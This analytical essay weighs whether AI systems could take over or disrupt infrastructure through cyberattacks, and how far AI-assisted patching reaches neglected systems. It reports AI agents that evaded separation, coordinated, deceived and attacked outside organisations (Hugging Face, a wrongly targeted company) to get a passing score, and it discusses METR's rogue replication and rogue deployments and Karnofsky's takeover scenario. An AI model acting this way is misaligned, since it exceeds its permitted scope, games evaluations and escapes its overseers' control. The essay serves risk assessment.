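Staff at a waterworks may be able to run pumps by hand, and a hospital can go back to paper for a while. An intruder cannot control a pump that its operators have disconnected, so these fallbacks are a strong reason to doubt that intruders could keep control of physical services. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that intruders could disrupt those services, because disconnecting systems also interrupts services, as it did in English hospitals during WannaCry.

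Manual operation also needs enough people who still know how to do it. Jackson (July 2026) argued in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience, the ability to keep going and recover after a disruption, should be a core part of national AI strategy. No country has had to run all its essential services by hand at once, so it is hard to say whether one could do so for days or months.

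Some researchers have asked whether governments could disconnect everything if an AI system had already spread around the world. Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND in 2025, examined three technical options that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice, with worldwide effect. The options were to shut down the global internet, to use specialised AI tools against the rogue system, or to detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse disables electronics.

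None of these measures gives much support to the claim that takeover is infeasible. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a summary of Vermeer's paper, reports that the internet has so many cables and so much redundancy that shutting it down may be practically impossible. A pulse strong enough to disable the rogue system's computers would also damage equipment that hospitals and defenders need. Anyone who built an AI tool to stop the rogue system would have to be confident that the tool was more trustworthy than its target. But Vermeer deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as disconnecting one company or one data centre. Past outbreaks ended partly through many such measures, without anyone turning off the internet.

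Governments would also have to know what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives were behind it. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need because the answer would shape how other countries responded. The exercise assumed that AI agents could spread this widely, so it tested the officials' response, not whether such an attack is possible.

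Another RAND paper is more hopeful and predicts that engineers can design practical safeguards for American infrastructure against even a superintelligent attacker (an AI system far more capable than people). The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to that paper, points out that such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect against a hostile state or a company that tried to seize power with an obedient AI. They would be valuable because they wouldn't depend on knowing the attacker's motives, but that isn't evidence that anybody can build them.

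### The case that takeover is possible

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Cold Takes essay, bases his own argument on numbers and coordination instead of superhuman intelligence. He assumes that a company develops an AI system able to do roughly any work a person could do remotely from a computer. Once the company has finished training it, the same hardware can run copies. In the estimates he uses, training takes about 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

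10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

This is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky then asks what would happen if all these copies worked together to overthrow humanity. He assumes they are hostile and leaves the reasons to later essays. He concludes that people should worry about them just as they would worry about hundreds of millions of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

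He agrees that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off the servers, but he expects a large enough population of them to find some way to protect themselves from this. Some people expect rival companies' systems to keep one another in check, but he replies that this fails if the systems cooperate against humans. He also expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

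Better computer security would address only a small part of this argument. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, so most of the copies would be running with their owners' permission. The weakest step is probably that the copies would coordinate. In the best recent evidence on this, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and cooperated for days. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. But the agents all belonged to one company and had similar tasks and a common obstacle, so they provide little evidence about whether competing companies' systems would cooperate against all their owners.

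METR studies a more limited possibility that it calls rogue replication. This is the ability of AI systems to avoid being shut down and to acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans. METR treats it as one of two main warning signs of a serious takeover risk, along with AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold.

METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. Using a deliberately fast trend, METR projected that this figure would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered rogue replication very unlikely at that level, more because of limits in reliability than in skill at breaking in. A system that has to hide from police and fraud investigators would need to carry out complicated operations with few mistakes, but earlier agents that could solve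 hour-long programming problems had failed badly at stocking a vending machine.

The forecast covered only six months and assumed that progress would not suddenly speed up. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) later assessed whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security measures.

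METR expected such rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and planned another assessment for late 2026. The agents it examined were older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so their weaknesses are poor evidence about the newest models. The participating companies could remove their non-public information from the report or withdraw without saying so. On the other hand, a small rogue deployment inside one company is very far from control of a country's computers, and the staff responsible for finding it have access to all the machines involved.

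### Attackers that do not want money

Lohn sorts attackers into six groups: states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. None of these is an AI system acting on its own. The closest match may be the insider, who can do great harm with modest technical skill because the organisation has already granted them access. But most of what researchers know about attacks comes from attacks by criminals, and that evidence applies only partly to other attackers.

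The technical findings apply well whatever the attacker wants. A patch closes a flaw to every attacker, and a machine without a network connection cannot be reached remotely. The data on slow repair matter just as much, because a server that is still unpatched after a year is open to anyone.

Evidence about which targets criminals choose is a much less reliable guide to other attackers. Herley's model assumes that attackers want a profit, but the AI systems that broke into outside organisations in 2026 had different reasons. METR found that most of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of the fictional target in its exercise. Expected profit would not have predicted either attack, so the victims would not have been safe even if they had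 been worthless to criminals.

Criminals also tend to reveal themselves. Someone who demands a ransom has to contact the victim, and a botnet that floods a website attracts attention. Figures on how quickly victims discover criminals may therefore underestimate how long an intruder that makes no demands would go unnoticed. The threat of arrest seems to have made Conficker's operators give up, but it would not deter an AI system. Switching off the servers it uses and blocking its connections would still work if people could identify them.

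None of this means that AI systems pursue lasting control. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight. In some of them, the model tried to stop the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. The agents in the Hugging Face case were far more coordinated and more deceptive, but they too were trying to get a passing score.

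80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to solve the problems they are given very aggressively, by whatever means are available. A model trained this way might seek extra computing power to help with a narrow task, even if it didn't value power in itself. It would have no obvious reason to keep the extra computing power once the task was over. Evidence from 2026 covers only tasks that lasted hours or days, so it can't show how a system with a longer-lasting goal would behave.

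### Break-ins, disruption and control

The evidence for many break-ins is strong enough to reject the first half of the fourth premise. Worms caused mass break-ins long before attackers had AI, and the PaperCut attacker used AI to carry out hundreds of break-ins. Automatic updates and better defences may limit the size of the next outbreak, but there is no reason in any of the arguments for infeasibility to expect large outbreaks to stop.

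The evidence on prolonged disruption is mixed. Past attacks, such as Slammer and the one that closed an American fuel pipeline, interrupted services for days. Attackers can cause such outages without keeping control of any machine, because owners must rebuild systems whose data the attackers have destroyed. But none of these cases involved months of disruption across a whole country.

Even states with a strong motive have achieved less with cyberattacks than many people expected. Lohn notes that cyberattacks played a fairly limited role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which relied mainly on conventional weapons, and that many experts consider the effects of cyberattacks so far small and reversible. This suggests that weeks of disruption at many organisations are more plausible than a lasting national collapse. This record is weaker evidence about AI systems that could attack many more targets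 at once, because recovery depends partly on a limited number of specialists.

Attempts at lasting control, unlike break-ins, have been rare. Conficker was the only serious attempt among the seven outbreaks, and one failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success. An attempt with a 95 percent chance of success would still fail one time in 20. Even ten failures in a row would not rule out a chance of about 26 percent per attempt at the usual 5 percent significance level (0.74^10 is about 5 percent). These calculations also assume that future attackers resemble past ones, which may not hold for an AI system that adapts to each target.

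Karnofsky, by contrast, gives reasons why a large, coordinated population of AI systems might win, but no observations of one, and his conclusion depends on assumptions about their number, abilities and goals. In the known intrusions, AI agents stayed on victims' systems for days at most, and nobody has observed an AI system keep control of a large network after the network's owner tried to remove it. Researchers would learn more about lasting control from such cases, including how long removal took, than from another count of break-ins.

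## Whether AI-assisted defence reaches neglected systems

The people who write and run software also have AI, and they might use it to fix flaws in neglected systems before criminals exploit them. A flaw in a school's print server, for example, stays open until someone finds it, writes, tests and releases a patch, and the school installs it. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws. It has helped less with writing and testing patches, and there is little evidence yet that it has helped with installing them.

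### Finding flaws and repairing them

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, the systems found 54 flaws that DARPA had planted, using four hours of computing time, and wrote working repairs for 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted and supplied repairs for 11. AI could therefore already write many repairs, at least under contest conditions.

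Companies that use AI on their own code have also fixed many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older model. Business customers of Anthropic's code scanner fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a weaker model already on sale.

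Open-source projects have been much slower. Anthropic itself scans their code and reports what it finds to the people who maintain each project, often as volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows the status of these findings as of November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
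| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired in the project's code | 629 |
| Repair installed by users | Not counted |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that went straight to maintainers without outside review. In November, about 12 percent of the reported flaws had a fix. In May the share was 14 percent, counting only serious flaws, and Anthropic explained then that most of the usual 90-day repair period remained. That explains less of the shortfall in November, although many of the reports counted then were also recent.

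A harsher assessment from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 repairs, 15 more than in early September, while the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813. These figures come from Anthropic's detailed public ledger, which lists fewer repairs than the dashboard. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same two months, from 421 to 629, but the models still found about 57 possible flaws for every repair.

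Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures, and adds that the public counts omit repairs that partners quietly make to their own products. The open-source figures therefore understate what the project has achieved. But they are more relevant to neglected systems, because small makers often build their products from open-source components and have nobody to maintain those components.

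Many of the reports also matter less than the models' ratings suggest. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity. The outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but the newer service leaves that checking to the maintainers.

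Checking bug reports takes time away from repairs. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly so they could catch up. In May, Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people who report flaws in popular open-source projects, had been paused since March because AI was finding so many bugs.

Some repairs are also hard to write safely. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known. On October 21, 2026, it received fixes for two critical flaws that could let strangers run their own code on a server. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), published by the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, explains that follow-up work to a 2024 audit had already found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. Fixing it required expert choices about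 compatibility and reliability, since a careless change could have broken other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation also blamed a shortage of resources and weaknesses in its own decision-making.

Later programmes have given more defenders access to the tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June. In August the company began giving business customers the results of scans by its stronger Mythos 5 model and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). A village dentist benefits only if a supplier uses such tools and gets the fix onto the practice's machines.

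### Why more repairs can leave slow owners worse off

Anthropic notes that a released repair may not be widely installed. Some repairs don't reach the version people download. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research into projects that had fixed a flaw in their main code but not in a released version, so a system's owner could install every available update and still have the flaw.

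For owners who install slowly, faster discovery lengthens the list of published flaws on their machines. On average,

published flaws open = repairs released per month × average patch lag in months

Suppose the software on the school's print server gets two security patches a month, each fixing one flaw, and the technician installs each patch six months late. The server then has 12 published but unpatched flaws at any time. If AI doubles the number of patches, the server has 24 such flaws. On a server that automatically installs each patch three days after release, the average would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

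Finding an existing flaw doesn't make the program weaker, but attackers can now read about a flaw they previously had to find themselves. Many updates include all the earlier repairs, so the technician may be able to fix all 24 flaws in one evening. Where each repair needs separate testing, more repairs mean more work. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) observes that most organisations couldn't keep up even before AI added to the work.

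A repair can also help attackers, because the change shows where the flaw was. In May 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Drupal, a system for managing websites, two days after the project released the repair. Maintainers often keep a flaw secret until the repair is ready, but open-source projects do much of their work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy is less useful because AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits. Projects therefore have reason to release repairs faster, but that doesn't help an owner who isn't watching for them.

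### Protecting systems whose owners do nothing

Automatic updates are the most direct remedy, and Deutsche Telekom's remote repair of its customers' routers worked in much the same way. But automatic updates don't reach products whose makers have closed or stopped supporting them, or machines such as pump controllers that operators can't restart whenever an update arrives. An intruder who takes over a maker's update system can also send malicious code to every customer, as happened with the Ukrainian accounting software through which NotPetya first spread. DeSouza points out that organisations have to weigh updating their code libraries at once against keeping versions they already trust.

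Network and cloud companies can protect unrepaired systems by filtering out attacks before they arrive. In the PaperCut campaign, a Cloudflare firewall stopped the agents at one server. A filter can block only the attacks it detects in traffic that passes through it, so it misses an intruder who is already on a dentist's network and moves from a laptop to an old scanner.

Internet providers can also quarantine customers with vulnerable devices. Çetin and colleagues followed 1,688 home customers of a medium-sized provider who were running services that attackers could misuse. Among customers the provider cut off, 87 percent fixed the problem, compared with 76 percent of those it only emailed. More than half of the customers who got no warning also stopped being vulnerable, partly because many of the services were only briefly online.

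Safe defaults worked well in Windows XP's Service Pack 2 because Microsoft could also change machines already in use. Most makers of cheap devices can't or don't do that.

Owners can remove unsupported devices altogether. In February 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to remove unsupported routers, firewalls and similar equipment over 12 to 18 months. The deadlines haven't passed, so there are no results yet. The closest evidence is that website owners quickly replaced certificates that browsers were about to reject, but a hospital scanner costs much more to replace than a certificate. The order also doesn't cover homes or small firms, which have many of the oldest devices.

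The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to take several of these measures. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to report exploited flaws from September 11, 2026, and to meet most of its other requirements from December 11, 2027. New products will need secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years. The reporting duty also covers older products, but the security requirements apply to a product already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies it. A camera sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for a decade without the Act requiring its maker to update it. The Act also can't secure updates from a manufacturer that has gone bankrupt. It is too early to measure the Act's effects.

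Someone other than the owner or maker could in principle secure neglected systems. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, writes that hundreds of millions of embedded devices can't easily be upgraded and will run vulnerable software "essentially forever". He also repeats a colleague's story about a maintainer who could have remotely repaired an old flaw on millions of devices, but whose lawyer advised that this would be illegal. Governments have sometimes obtained permission to intervene. Healey describes an unprecedented court order that let US law enforcement enter victims' computers and remove malware after the Hafnium attacks, which hit tens of thousands of machines. Investigators removed the malware but left the owners to patch the flaws.

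### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies didn't name the affected methods or publish how they found the weaknesses, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

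Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries affected some systems now in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to move their high-risk systems first.

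Nothing in the companies' announcement suggests that criminals knew of the weaknesses, and owners were replacing the older cryptography because of quantum computers, not crime. Survival should be better evidence of security for cryptography than for a print server, because cryptographers deliberately try to break each other's methods. Anthropic and OpenAI write that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but some flaws went unnoticed despite those attempts.

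The replacement methods already existed when the companies found the weaknesses, so this case also shows installation separately from the earlier steps. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish their own switch several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Both are large technical companies that know exactly what the weaknesses are. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also signed by seven other companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, offers help with making the change across the internet.

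Popular software can change quickly. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys, helped by browsers that update themselves. Other equipment will take longer, because both ends of a connection have to support the new methods. A waterworks might update its central computer but have remote sensors that support only the old methods. If the sensors' maker no longer exists, the waterworks must replace them, protect the connection in some other way or accept the risk.

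### How long the dangerous period lasts

In an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron expect AI to favour attackers at first and describe how defenders might catch up. AI would help more people find flaws, and security teams would make the search routine. Vendors would then fix flaws before releasing their software, and eventually organisations would find and fix flaws in the software they use, without waiting for the vendor. That last stage could help with unsupported products, but it raises questions about who is liable if an organisation's own fix breaks something, and someone still has to run the AI agents. The writers call all of this speculation and don't predict outright that defenders will win.

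Other writers also expect software to become safer eventually, but focus more on the danger before then. Healey compares the coming years to a forest fire that clears out old software, and expects AI defences to benefit mainly the "security one percent" of well-funded organisations and the customers of the largest platforms. DeSouza, an executive at Google, calls the transition a "critical window of risk", and Anthropic also warns of a period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. Google and Anthropic sell security products, so they benefit when customers see the threat as urgent, but the repair counts support their concern.

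Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an August 2026 letter that organisations had only months to prepare. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter calls this period a "defenders' window" for fixing weaknesses that have built up over years. A browser maker can fix many weaknesses in a few months, but devices that nobody can update stay online until their owners replace them. If every new device were secure from tomorrow and owners replaced 15 percent of the remaining old ones each year, 44 percent of the old ones would still be in use after five years (0.85^5).
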